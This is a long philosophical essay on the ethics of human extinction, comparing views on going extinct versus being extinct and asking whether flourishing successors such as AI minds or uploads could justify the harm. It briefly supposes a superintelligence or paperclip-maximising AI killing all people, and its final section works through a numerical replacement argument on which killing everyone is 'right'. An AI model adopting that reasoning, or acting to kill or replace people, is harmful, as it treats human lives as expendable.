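# Going extinct, being extinct, and whether a successor can justify the harm

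## The two stages of extinction and what counts as a successor

In the everyday sense, humans will be extinct once the last member of *Homo sapiens* has died. Philosophers ask whether this would be bad, whether causing or allowing it would be wrong, and why. Until the nineteenth century, hardly anyone in the West thought human extinction possible, because most people believed that no link in God's chain of creatures could disappear, and Christians expected history to end in eternal life. A connected literature on the ethics of extinction has formed only in the last twenty years or so.

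Part of that literature concerns the possibility that humanity, unlike the dodo, might leave a successor, such as a species descended from ours or a population of conscious machines. These successors might live as well as people do now, or much better. Some writers think little or nothing would then be lost. But people may have suffered and died to make room for the successors, and it is not obvious that a happy future would justify that harm.

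### Going extinct and being extinct

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who has written much of this literature, separates two stages of extinction. Going extinct is the process or event in which the members of the species die out, and being extinct is the state after nobody remains. Torres compares the two to dying and being dead. One person may fear the pain of dying but not dread nonexistence, while another may dread nonexistence even if the dying is gentle. Both would agree that a plague that kills everyone would be terrible, but for different reasons.

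The comparison with a single person's death is rough, because others remain to mourn that person. After the last human dies, there is nobody for whom humanity's absence could be a misfortune, and much of the argument depends on whether that matters.

The two stages can vary independently. A war fought with engineered pathogens and a worldwide decision to have no more children lead to the same empty world. In the war, billions of people suffer and die early. After the decision, everyone alive lives out a natural lifespan and the species dies out over roughly 120 years, though the last generation might be miserable. The two routes differ in their process harms, which are harms to people alive while it happens, including pain, terror, early death, and any despair at knowing that nobody will follow. An instant, unforeseen annihilation would spare people the pain and terror, but most philosophers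 would still count it as a grave harm to each of them because each loses the rest of a life. A follower of Epicurus would disagree, since Epicurus held that death cannot harm the one who dies.

Almost everyone, including most people who want humanity to end, accepts that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death. Torres calls this the consensus view. It is a minimal claim, and people disagree about whether extinction would be bad for any other reason.

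### Three positions on the end of humanity

The equivalence view, which Torres holds with some qualifications, replaces the "at least" in the consensus view with "only", so that the badness of extinction is just the badness of going extinct. A violent extinction would be as bad as any catastrophe could be, because no other catastrophe could have so many victims, but a painless and voluntary one would not be bad at all. Many who think this way start from a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued along these lines in the 1960s that there would be nothing bad about everyone freely choosing to have no children, and so people have no obligation to keep the species going.

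On the further-loss view, being extinct is bad too, because of what is then missing. A violent end is therefore bad in two ways, and a painless, voluntary one is still very bad. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. Many further-loss theorists also claim that the loss afterwards is far greater than the loss from the deaths themselves. Derek Parfit made this claim when he compared a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone.

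People who think human extinction would be a loss disagree about what would be lost. Many say it is the happiness of all the people who would have lived. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops the idea that humanity has important work underway and that it would be a pity to leave it unfinished. Others hold that humanity is valuable in itself, apart from the value of people's good lives. The philosopher James Fanciullo rejects this view because he thinks it inevitably produces conflicts of value. The disagreement affects whether a successor could make up for the loss. Any being capable of happiness could supply the missing happiness, and a clever enough one could continue unfinished science. But if humanity itself is what matters, perhaps nothing else could replace it.

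Pro-extinctionists hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Philosophical pessimists believe this because they think life is not worth living, and some radical environmentalists believe it because of what people do to the rest of nature. Nearly all pro-extinctionists reject violence. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children, and David Benatar, the best-known defender of the view that procreation is wrong, accepts only that kind of extinction. Most pro-extinctionists would welcome a painless, voluntary end. They would condemn a violent one for the harm it did, but still think the world was better without people. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* describes an exception, the efilists ("life" spelled backwards), perhaps a few hundred people who would push a button to end all life.

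### Who counts as human

All of this takes "humanity" to mean *Homo sapiens*. Some of the best-known writers on extinction use the word quite differently, and it is easy to miss. Nick Bostrom, whose papers did much to shape the study of risks to humanity's survival, defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and also for any descendants we may have whose moral status is at least comparable with ours, even if they belong to another species and even if they are not biological. (A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as a child does and a stone does not.)

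Under these definitions, every member of *Homo sapiens* could die without human extinction occurring. Say that humanity is extinct if there were once instances of it and now there are none. Suppose an artificial superintelligence built on Earth kills all of the more than eight billion people alive and continues to exist. It is intelligent and originated on Earth, so it is an instance of humanity by Bostrom's definition, and humanity is not extinct. Greaves and MacAskill's definition also requires that the machine be our descendant and have the right moral status, but if it meets those conditions, the result is the same.

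Under the wide definitions, a massacre may not count as an extinction, but anyone who adopts them can still call it a genocide and a horror. It could also count as a disaster under Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk, which *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) criticises. That definition covers the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A superintelligence that killed everyone and then did nothing of value would presumably fall under the second clause. The hard case is one that killed everyone and went on to found a splendid civilisation, because that clause might not cover it.

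Bostrom defines "humanity" so widely because, in his view, membership of a biological species, which biologists may define by the ability to interbreed, does not match what we have reason to value. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, cares about humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and says the word should include any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns collects cases that seem to support the same view. In one, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's capacity to reason, which ends art, science and complex language. In a third, every human being leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. Many people would say that humanity is over in each case, even though the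 species survives.

The cases show that the survival of the species is not enough for humanity to survive, but they don't show that it is unnecessary. Finneron-Burns defines humanity more narrowly than Bostrom does, as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity would end if machines replaced people, even if the machines could do everything that people can. She borrows a distinction from Bernard Williams to explain why the definition should include bodies. From the point of view of the cosmos it may not matter which species thinks and sings, but it matters to us that our own kind does, because we feel a kinship with it. A defender of the wide definitions could accept that people feel this kinship and still doubt that it should guide them. Bostrom and Finneron-Burns describe the same event differently partly because they value different things, so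 the ordinary meanings of the words can't settle their disagreement.

*AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) draws a useful distinction between terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, and final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Every final extinction is therefore terminal, but if our species dies out and leaves posthuman successors, the extinction is terminal but not final. The terms come from a longer list of at least six types of extinction in Torres's 2024 book *Human Extinction*.

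Torres adds normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have. The usual example is consciousness. If the inhabitants of a world just like ours wrote poems and sat in bars but felt nothing, many people would say that their world contained nothing of value, and that leaving the Earth to them would be no better than leaving it to nobody. In a stock example, someone instructs an artificial intelligence to make as many paperclips as it can, and it kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies. Torres would count this as a terminal and a normative extinction but not a final one, because the AI survives and "successor" here means anything that comes after.

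That is a very broad use of the word "successor". Those who think a successor could make up for the loss of humanity use it more narrowly, to mean a population of beings with moral status that takes humanity's place. An unfeeling paperclip machine adds no good lives, so the question of whether such lives could justify the deaths does not arise.

Someone can be a further-loss theorist about final extinction and a pro-extinctionist about terminal extinction, regarding the first as the greatest of losses but looking forward to the second, provided that worthy successors are there first. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, finds this combination common in Silicon Valley and accuses its adherents of a linguistic trick, in which they say that human extinction must not happen and listeners agree without realising that *Homo sapiens* may have no place in the plan.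 The confusion is real, but the charge of trickery is harder to sustain against Bostrom, Ord, or Greaves and MacAskill, who all explain their terms in print. In the Truthdig essay, Torres also allows that some of those accused are merely indifferent to the species' survival once posthumans have arrived. Torres calls this view extinction neutralism, but adds that in practice it would come to much the same thing as wanting the species gone.

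### Descendants, newcomers and altered persons

Successors could arise in quite different ways, and not all of them require anyone to die early.

Our descendants might change gradually, through natural selection or through genetic modification spread over many generations, until they could no longer interbreed with people like us. *Homo sapiens* would then be gone by the biological test, but no one need have lost anything. Parents would have had children slightly unlike themselves and died natural deaths. Bostrom thinks such a change might be very desirable, depending on what we became. A faster change would be more disruptive. Torres imagines genetic engineers producing a new species within one or two generations, after which the remaining members of the old one die out. Those unmodified people would live to see a world run by the new species, and how they fared would depend on how it treated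 them.

New beings might instead take the place of people who die. The standard example is artificial minds, a separate lineage that people build rather than give birth to. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully expected thinking machines to supplant the human race and called them its artificial progeny. Although "progeny" may suggest an inheritance, the machines are not the people they replace, and their doing well does not make things go well for those people. This holds if the makers have fewer and fewer children until none remain, and also if the machines kill them, in which case the machines benefit from a replacement that harms people.

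The same persons might also carry on in an altered form. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Torres quotes, wants people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, though he wants to keep a body of some kind. Mind uploading goes further. Bostrom describes it as transferring a mind from a brain to a computer that emulates the brain's neural network, with memories, skills, values and consciousness intact. If everyone uploaded and the procedure worked as described, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct even though nobody had died.

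Philosophers disagree about whether you would survive being uploaded. Massimo Pigliucci thinks that pressing the upload button would be an expensive, technologically sophisticated form of suicide. Torres argues for the same conclusion. A program can be copied, so there could be two copies of your uploaded mind, one in France and one in China. If both are you, you are in two places at once, and if one of them stops running, you are both alive and dead. Since that makes no sense, Torres concludes that selves cannot be copied and that an upload of your mind is not you. This argument may be too quick. It gives a good reason to deny that both copies are you, but it does not rule out that a single upload, never duplicated, would be you. Settling that would require a theory of what makes someone the same person over time, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

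If the upload is the original person, uploading resembles surgery, because someone may go through something unpleasant for their own later good, and that good could make it worthwhile. If the upload is somebody new, the original person has died and been replaced. In that case, people in a world that had uploaded itself would have consented to being replaced in the mistaken belief that they would survive.

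### Judging the change

The hard case is a harmful transition, in which people suffer and die as humanity is replaced, and a flourishing successor follows. Whether the whole sequence of events, including the deaths, is better or worse than some alternative is a separate question from whether anyone would act rightly in bringing it about, though the two are easy to confuse. Moral philosophers have a few terms for this distinction.

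Welfare is how well a life goes for the being who lives it. Accounts differ on what makes a life go well, such as pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods like friendship and knowledge. According to the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains a greater sum of welfare. On this view, a hundred beings with a welfare of 1 each (a sum of 100) is a better outcome than ten beings with a welfare of 5 each (a sum of 50). It doesn't matter whether the beings are human or artificial, or whether the same individuals exist in both outcomes.

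The total view ranks outcomes but does not by itself determine what anyone should do. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available act has a better outcome. Combining this with the total view gives total utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory. Consequentialists can also rank outcomes in other ways, for instance by giving extra weight to those who are worst off. The philosopher Michael Da Silva argues that extinction is not necessarily bad on most plausible consequentialist theories, since the present generation could gain enough from being the last to offset the loss of everything that would have come later, even without a successor.

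Deontologists deny that ranking outcomes is enough to determine how people may act. On their view, some acts, such as killing the innocent, can be wrong even when they would lead to the best available outcome. A deontologist could care about outcomes, agree that a world full of happy successors would be better than the present one, and still hold that nobody may kill the present inhabitants to bring it about.

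Suppose the successors are conscious, numerous and happy, but the people who came before them died frightened and too early. Almost everyone agrees that those deaths were bad, but philosophers disagree about whether a good final state can justify a harmful way of reaching it.

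## What the victims lose and what is lost after them

When an animal species dies out, other species sometimes evolve to fill its place, and biodiversity may then recover, though this can take thousands or even millions of years. An article on animal extinctions at IAI, a philosophy website, accepts this but argues that the most compelling reason for concern is that individual animals usually suffer a good deal while their species is dying out. The later evolution of new species does nothing to relieve that suffering.

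The harm of human extinction divides in much the same way. A successor could not restore what people lost as they died, but it might restore much of what the world would lack afterwards, depending on whether it is sentient (able to feel) and how closely it is tied to human culture.

### Pain, death and despair

Most ways of going extinct would cause suffering. In *A good exit*, Handfield imagines runaway climate change turning the oceans acid, after which harvests fail, countries fight over food, and civilisation collapses amid spreading disease. He points out that we have reason to spare people this suffering whether or not they are the last of their kind, since a famine is no easier to bear when other people survive it. The suffering would also be over before a successor could do anything about it. If a child spends three days dying of a plague, those days are no less bad because the planet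 later becomes pleasant.

Early death is a harder case. Epicurus argued that it does not harm the person who dies, because the dead are not there to experience it. Handfield accepts the usual reply, the deprivation account, which holds that death can be bad for people who never experience it, because it takes away good things they would otherwise have had.

Handfield cites a version by the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which the value of a death to the person who dies is how well their life actually goes minus how well it would have gone in the most similar course of events without the death. If a woman's life is worth 30 when she dies at thirty, and would have been worth 75 if she had lived to eighty, her death is worth −45 to her. If a man of ninety dies in his sleep the night before what would have been a month of agony, his death may not harm him.

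The two views lead to very different conclusions about an instant, unforeseen extinction. Someone who agreed with Epicurus and also held the equivalence view would have to conclude that it wasn't bad at all, which is hard to believe of an event that kills eight billion people. On the deprivation account, it harms nearly everyone, and usually the young most of all, because they had the most to lose. It may not harm people with only misery ahead, since they would lose nothing by it. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, finds it plausible that extinction would be bad for "many of us", and he ties this to how our lives go overall.

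The deprivation account also gives the loss a definite size. Everyone now alive will eventually die anyway, so a catastrophe takes a limited number of years from each of them. If it took forty years on average, eight billion people would lose 320 billion years in total.

A successor cannot give the woman who died those years back. Both numbers in Bradley's subtraction measure how things go for her, so the happiness of a later being is not part of either. The only exception would be if, as some philosophers believe, what others do after her death could make her own life go better.

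People who know that humanity is about to end may also suffer in a way that victims of other catastrophes typically do not, because they know that everyone they love will die too and that nobody will come after them. Torres calls this the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis, and points out that the usual consolation, "it isn't the end of the world", would be false. Writers have explored the idea for about two hundred years. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a pandemic destroys humanity and leaves the narrator, Lionel Verney, alone and distraught. Benatar opposes procreation, but he makes an exception because of the misery the last generations would face. He allows that people might be justified in having some more children so that the population shrinks in stages, which he calls phased extinction.

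The philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggests that the despair might go so deep because much of what people value in their ordinary activities depends on there being others, later on, who value similar things. A researcher working towards a treatment that will take forty years would have an obvious reason to stop. Scheffler expects the damage to go well beyond such projects, with many people becoming despondent and detached from things that had given their lives value. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, compares the blow to the one suffered by people who had planned to have children and discover that they can't. Handfield adds that if what matters is having a future, and not just believing in one, the last people suffer this loss even if they never learn of it. The victims of the instant extinction would then have lost something before it happened, without feeling any different.

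Dying people might despair less if they knew that beings they cared about would carry on, though the news could easily make things worse if those beings were the ones killing them. A successor might spare them some suffering in this way, but it could not later make up for the suffering of people who died believing, wrongly, that all was lost.

The size of these harms is hard to keep in mind. Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about nuclear weapons, thought people were incapable of imagining or feeling the enormity of an extinction they had become able to cause. The psychologist Paul Slovic has written about a related failing, psychic numbing, in which our empathy dwindles as the number of victims grows. The fourth death in a killing spree feels quite different from the 1,984,724th in a war, although each adds one dead person. Torres recommends breaking large numbers into smaller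 ones. It may also help to know that reading out eight billion names, at one a second and without sleeping, would take about 250 years.

Numbness to large numbers of victims doesn't add to their suffering, but it makes it easier for other people to accept that suffering in exchange for something else. We are just as numb to trillions of future people, but those who argue from the trillions multiply instead of relying on feeling. A reader who multiplies for future people but relies on sympathy for present ones will get the comparison wrong.

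### What the world would lack

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that extinction would prevent about 500 trillion people from living. He assumed that the species would otherwise last another ten million years, with an average lifetime of a hundred years and a steady population of five billion, roughly the population when he wrote. Later estimates that allow for settling other galaxies and running minds on computers go as high as a 1 followed by 58 zeros. Beckstead, Singer and Wage think the absence of future generations would be far worse than the painful deaths of billions. They ask readers to imagine that the Toba eruption, which may have brought our ancestors close to extinction about 70,000 years ago, had killed them all, so that nobody who has lived since would have existed.

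The large number of possible future people makes extinction a loss only if their lives would be good. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, thinks extinction is clearly better than an indefinitely long future in which everyone is miserable. The welfare of other animals may count too. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses how their suffering might lead us to take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. He adds that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for any artificial minds that we come to share the world with and regard as tools.

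If good lives are all that would be lost after human extinction, a successor could make up for the loss by living good lives of its own. Coghlan's *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* describes the utilitarian R. M. Hare's view that what matters is the total satisfaction of preferences. On this view, dogs and cows could replace humans without loss if the total were as high. A successor would have to be sentient, or at least have preferences that matter morally, and its life would have to go well. Great intelligence would not be enough and might not be necessary.

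It is less clear what going well would involve. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which live in bliss but have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. These machines might restore everything that extinction took away, and more, if only pleasant experience matters, but almost nothing if a good life also needs knowledge and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product than a sum. Suppose we score a successor from 0 to 1 on each of five things, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and multiply the scores. If it scores 0.9 on all five, the product is about 0.59. If one score falls to 0.1 and the others stay the same, the product falls below 0.07.

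Coghlan himself thinks that extinction would end more than the satisfaction of preferences. An empty world would have no science, art, law or philosophy. We have no grounds for assuming that nobody will equal Bach or Shakespeare, even if nobody surpasses them, and extinction would deprive the world of whatever later artists might have made. Existing works would also be lost once nobody was left to repair the museums. Shelley's Verney lists similar losses, from poetry and sculpture to laughter.

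A sufficiently capable successor could do science and look after the museums, and it might preserve the Rembrandts even if it felt nothing. But destroying a Rembrandt is usually thought wrong, as Coghlan acknowledges, because people love the painting and marvel at it, and an unfeeling machine would do neither. Coghlan also values the variety among human beings, even in how they walk or tilt their heads, and a billion copies of one contented mind would lack that variety however well they painted.

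Scheffler argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. This gives a reason to think that even a cultured and sentient successor might leave something missing. Someone who loves human singing, family celebrations and jokes wants those things to continue, not just things of equal merit. A human being could reasonably regret the change even if the successor had its own equivalents, perhaps better ones, much as a person who loves a dying language regrets its loss even though the last speakers' grandchildren speak another one well.

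Another possible loss is the capacity to respond to moral reasons, which Ord values in human beings. He suggests that they may be the only moral agents who will ever arise in the universe. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, thought that morality exists in the physical world through human beings, and he concluded that we must not destroy the possibility of such life in the future. A successor could take over this role only if it could act for moral reasons. Contented cows presumably can't, but even a successor that had killed everyone might be able to. Only moral agents can do wrong, so if the killing was a wrong on its part, it already had the capacity that Ord and Jonas care about.

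The other losses depend more on the successor's relation to us. One is the unfinished business that Knutzen writes about, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Handfield has a simple model of how later generations can benefit earlier ones by taking up their projects. He writes the wellbeing of generation *i*, when there are *n* generations in all, as

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

Here *p* stands for private goods, which a generation produces and enjoys itself, and *s* for shared goods, which it gets when later generations take part in its projects. Handfield holds that our lives go better if our descendants uphold just institutions we began, even if we are dead by then. Shared goods can also be negative. If later generations destroyed the greatest artworks and replaced them with hideous kitsch, that might make our lives less valuable as well as theirs.

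On Handfield's account, shared goods require later generations to be culturally continuous with us, but not to belong to our species. If unrelated aliens in a remote part of the universe happened to achieve exactly what we had hoped our descendants would, that would add nothing to our wellbeing. Machines could add something if they had learned from our libraries and taken up our unsolved problems, but not if they had reached the same theorems on their own. Handfield accepts that some generation must eventually face the despair of being the last, so postponing extinction only passes the misfortune on. But if *Homo sapiens* died out and left culturally continuous successors, the last humans would not be the last generation in the sense that matters to him.

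A successor comes closest to benefiting the dead when it takes up their projects. If Handfield is right, finishing those projects can raise *s* for people who died in the catastrophe. It cannot raise *p*, because the years they lost, and the pleasures those years would have held, are private goods that no later achievement adds to.

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, two other philosophers whom Fanciullo discusses, argue that people long dead also have a stake in what comes next. Past people made grave sacrifices for future generations and for the long-term future of the species, and they hold that these sacrifices will have been worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. Whether a successor could make the sacrifices worthwhile instead depends on what the people who made them had in mind. A reformer who went to prison so that strangers might one day be free might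 be glad of free machines, but a woman who starved so that her children could eat probably would not regard machines as a substitute for them.

Anders thought that extinction would also be a "second death" for everyone who had already died, because with nobody left to remember them, it would be as if they had never existed. A successor could prevent this if it kept the records and took an interest in them, but it might just as easily delete them to free up storage. The loss may be smaller than Anders suggests, since most people's names are forgotten within a few generations even when humanity survives.

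The philosopher Johann Frick thinks that humanity, like great works of art and wonders of nature, is valuable in itself, and that we should try to preserve things that are valuable in this way. If he is right, no successor could fully replace humanity, just as a fine new cathedral doesn't fully replace one that has burned down.

Fanciullo's objection to this view begins with a future in which every life is just barely not worth living. The lives are then improved one at a time until every life is just barely worth living. He thinks most people would prefer extinction to the first future, but would prefer the last future to extinction. If only welfare counts, the preference switches once the good in people's lives exceeds the bad. But if humanity's survival has a value of its own, the preference should switch earlier, and we would have to prefer some futures with more bad than good to extinction.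 Fanciullo finds this implausible, and he thinks Frick could avoid it only by arbitrarily restricting when humanity's value counts. Frick could also accept the result. People put up with some loss of welfare for the sake of other valuable things, and a small surplus of bad over good might be worth accepting for the sake of humanity. If Fanciullo's argument succeeds, though, a successor would have less to replace, because humanity's survival would have no value of its own.

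Its defenders can set aside at least one other supposed loss, that humanity would have died young if it ended soon. Lenman doubts that this means anything, because whether today is the childhood or the old age of the species depends on how long the species lasts. Handfield agrees that a longer history is not better in itself. He imagines two histories with the same number of equally good lives. One is short, with a population about the size of New York City's, and the other is much longer, with a population about the size of the English town of Swindon. He sees no reason to prefer either.

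### A fourth outcome

Parfit's comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Coghlan quotes in full, has three outcomes. A fourth belongs beside them here:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100 per cent.
4. A nuclear war that kills 100 per cent, after which a successor flourishes.

Parfit expected most people to think that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people was greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. He thought the second difference was "very much greater". On Coghlan's reading, Parfit thought this mainly because extinction would end moral philosophy just when it had begun to escape the influence of religion and might make great progress. A utilitarian could agree with Parfit for a different reason, which is that extinction would prevent billions of years of happiness.

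He was right about most people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public about the three outcomes. They had the smaller catastrophe kill 80 per cent of people instead of 99, which should have made the step to extinction look larger, because it now killed another 20 per cent instead of 1. They asked everyone who ranked the outcomes in the expected order which difference was greater, and gave different groups different versions of the story. The table gives the share who chose the difference between near-extinction and extinction.

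| Version of the story | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, and the text draws attention to the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survival would lead to a very long and very happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think first of the victims. Fewer do so when the victims are zebras or when people are sterilised rather than killed, although the US result for sterilisation fell just short of statistical significance. The promise of a happy future made the largest difference. But it is hard to tell which loss people minded, because those who read about that future also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. The fourth outcome could satisfy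 someone who minded only the missing happiness, but perhaps not someone who minded the end of human culture.

A further-loss theorist thinks the third outcome is much worse than the second because of what is missing afterwards, and much of that is present in the fourth. Suppose that the successor does about as well as the survivors of the 99 per cent war and their descendants would have done. The fourth outcome then differs from the second mainly in having another 80 million deaths, 1 per cent of eight billion. About as many people died in the Second World War, but many further-loss theorists think this number small beside the loss of the whole future, so they may place the fourth outcome only a little below the second. If the successor does much better, someone who simply adds up welfare may place the fourth outcome above peace. A further-loss theorist who cares chiefly about humanity itself,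 or about human songs and jokes, will still place it close to the third.

An equivalence theorist can care how the successors fare once they exist, but cannot say that their good lives make humanity's extinction any less bad. The same people die in the same way in the third and fourth outcomes, so the extinction is equally bad in both. Each is worse than the second outcome by 80 million deaths, plus any extra despair from knowing that this is the end. Compared with the 7.9 billion deaths in the second outcome, this difference isn't large either, so an equivalence theorist doesn't think the fourth outcome is vastly worse than the second. The successor isn't the reason, since the extinction would be just as bad if the successor disappeared the next morning. Only a change in the process of going extinct could make it less bad, for example if the dying took comfort in what was to follow.

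Pro-extinctionists expect the world to improve once people are gone, and a successor could spoil that improvement. Nearly all of them would still condemn both of the wars that kill everyone. Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He would presumably rank the fourth outcome below the third, because the fourth contains a new population that would have been better off never existing. A radical environmentalist's ranking would depend on what the successor did to the forests. Those who want *Homo sapiens* to make way for something better would prefer the fourth outcome to the third, but might still object to the war. None of these rankings settles whether the killing violated anyone's rights.

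### Extinction at zero

A ranking of outcomes should consider the whole of each outcome, including how people died, which is easy to leave out by accident. For example, Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale for the value of possible futures assigns 1 to the best future humanity could feasibly reach and 0 to extinction, which they define as the human population going to zero with no morally valuable successor replacing it.

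In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum post that summarised the essay in August 2025, a reader called OscarD objected that the essay valued extinction at zero without specifying how it happened. OscarD thought the value should be negative if the population went to zero violently and painfully, but positive if it did so pleasantly over a million years, and assumed that the essay meant something like everyone painlessly ceasing to exist tomorrow. MacAskill accepted the criticism, replying that the essay should at least have said "near-term extinction" and that an outcome would have to be very specific to have a value of exactly zero.

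Any outcome can serve as the zero point, but it is a problem to give a single value to outcomes that differ in how people die. The definition specifies only the population's final state, so a massacre and a gentle decline both receive a value of 0.

This can change which choice looks better, because Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. If the best future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, an even chance of either is worth 0.5, which beats a guaranteed future worth 0.45. Now suppose the extinction would be violent, and we value it at −0.2 for illustration. The gamble is then worth 0.4, half of 1 plus half of −0.2, and the guaranteed future is the better choice. But someone who expects the best future to contain trillions of happy lives may value even a violent extinction so close to 0 that how it happens hardly affects the result.

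The fourth outcome doesn't count as extinction under this definition, because a morally valuable successor has replaced humanity. Its value is whatever we assign to that future as a whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill intend their scale to rank whole outcomes, so a careful user could still subtract something for the eight billion people who died at the start, but the definition doesn't require it.

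## How adding up welfare can favour killing and replacing everyone

The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare across all lives. That sum includes the suffering of people who die in a harmful transition, but it also includes all the welfare that comes afterwards. A successor that flourishes for thousands of years can add more welfare than the transition destroyed, and total utilitarians then seem committed to saying that the killing was right. Critics call this the replacement argument and offer it as a reason to reject total utilitarianism. Some utilitarians accept the conclusion and keep the theory.

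### From the sum to the killing

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defines traditional total act-utilitarianism as the theory that an act is right if no other available act would lead to a greater sum of welfare, with negative welfare subtracted from positive, and wrong otherwise. This is a criterion of rightness, so whether an act is right does not depend on what the person doing it had in mind. A dictator who killed out of hatred, and had never heard of utilitarianism, would have acted rightly by this criterion if no alternative would have led to a greater sum.

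The replacement argument needs only a few steps from there:

1. Only the size of the sum matters. It makes no difference whose welfare it is, or whether that individual would have existed anyway.
2. Suppose somebody can painlessly kill every human being and create successors whose lives will contain, in total, exactly as much welfare as the rest of human history would have done.
3. The two sums are equal. If no other available act leads to a greater one, killing everyone is permissible.
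4. Now suppose the successors will do slightly better. Sparing humanity leads to a smaller sum than an available alternative, so sparing humanity is wrong.
5. If the killing hurts, the suffering lowers the successors' side of the comparison. Killing everyone is still right as long as their extra welfare is at least as great as the suffering.

The first step is the one to question, because it treats creating a happy being as the same kind of gain as making an existing being happier. Peter Singer, a utilitarian best known for his work on animals, distinguishes two views in *Taking Life* (2011), a chapter posted by the National Humanities Center. On the total view, we should maximise welfare even if the best way to do so is to create beings who would not otherwise have existed. On the prior existence view, we should maximise the welfare only of beings whose existence is already a given, so the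 happiness of possible successors would be no reason to replace existing beings with them.

The prior existence view blocks the argument, but McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, points out that it also removes any reason, apart from effects on others, not to create someone whose whole life would be misery. Singer thinks we do something bad if we knowingly create a miserable being, and he finds it hard to explain why creating a happy one would not then be good. Anyone persuaded by that parallel has accepted most of the argument's first step.

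The same reasoning is familiar from debates about meat. An entry in the Encyclopedia of Food and Agricultural Ethics describes a farmer who repeatedly kills and replaces hens. If the hens have pleasant lives and quick deaths, and the income from selling them pays for raising more hens who would not otherwise exist, killing each one early can maintain or raise total welfare. Singer notes that the food writer Michael Pollan revived this defence of meat eating in *The Omnivore's Dilemma*. If the argument works for hens only because total welfare doesn't depend on whose welfare it is, it should work for people too.

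*Against Animal Replaceability*, a paper on the farming case, makes a different objection. It argues that the new hen's life can make up for the killing in a consequentialist's sum only if that life is a consequence of the killing. But a farmer who kills one hen and then breeds another has performed two acts, and the new life follows from both together, not from the killing alone. This objection may work against replacing hens, but it is much weaker against replacing humanity, because a single act could cause both the killing and the replacement, as when somebody switches on a machine that will kill everyone and then build the successors. A utilitarian could also treat the two acts as a single plan and compare it with other plans.

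### Eight billion people and 1 per cent

An example shows how small the successors' advantage can be. All its figures are invented.

Eight billion people are alive, all aged 40. Each would live to 80 and enjoy one unit of welfare a year. As people died others would be born, and humanity would continue at that size for 10,000 years. Somebody can kill all eight billion instead, and the pain and terror would cost each victim one unit, enough to wipe out the good of a whole year. Equally many successors would take their place at once. They would have the same lifespans and keep up the same numbers for the same 10,000 years, but each would enjoy 1.01 units a year, 1 per cent more than a human being does. In billions of units, counting from now on:

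| | Humanity continues | Successors take over |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare in the next 40 years | 320 | 323.2 |
| Welfare in the 9,960 years after that | 79,680 | 80,476.8 |
| Suffering of the victims | 0 | −8 |
| Total | 80,000 | 80,792 |

If these are the only two options, total utilitarianism makes it right to kill everyone and wrong to spare them.

The table counts the process harm at full weight, so a unit of a victim's suffering lowers the total by as much as a unit of a successor's happiness raises it. A utilitarian who favours the replacement can therefore accept that the killing was painful and that the pain mattered, because the successors' extra welfare adds more to the total than the suffering subtracts.

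The harm of the victims' early deaths is harder to find in the totals. On the deprivation account, each victim loses forty good years, for a combined loss of 320 billion units. But the total view only adds up the welfare that occurs in each outcome, without counting losses separately. In the second outcome, the successors enjoy 323.2 billion units during the same forty years. The first row of the table, which covers exactly the years the victims lost, therefore favours the killing by 3.2 billion. The deaths would lower the total by more only if nobody lived during those years. If the successors arrived forty years late, their total would fall by 323.2 billion, to about 80,469 billion, which is still more than humanity would have reached.

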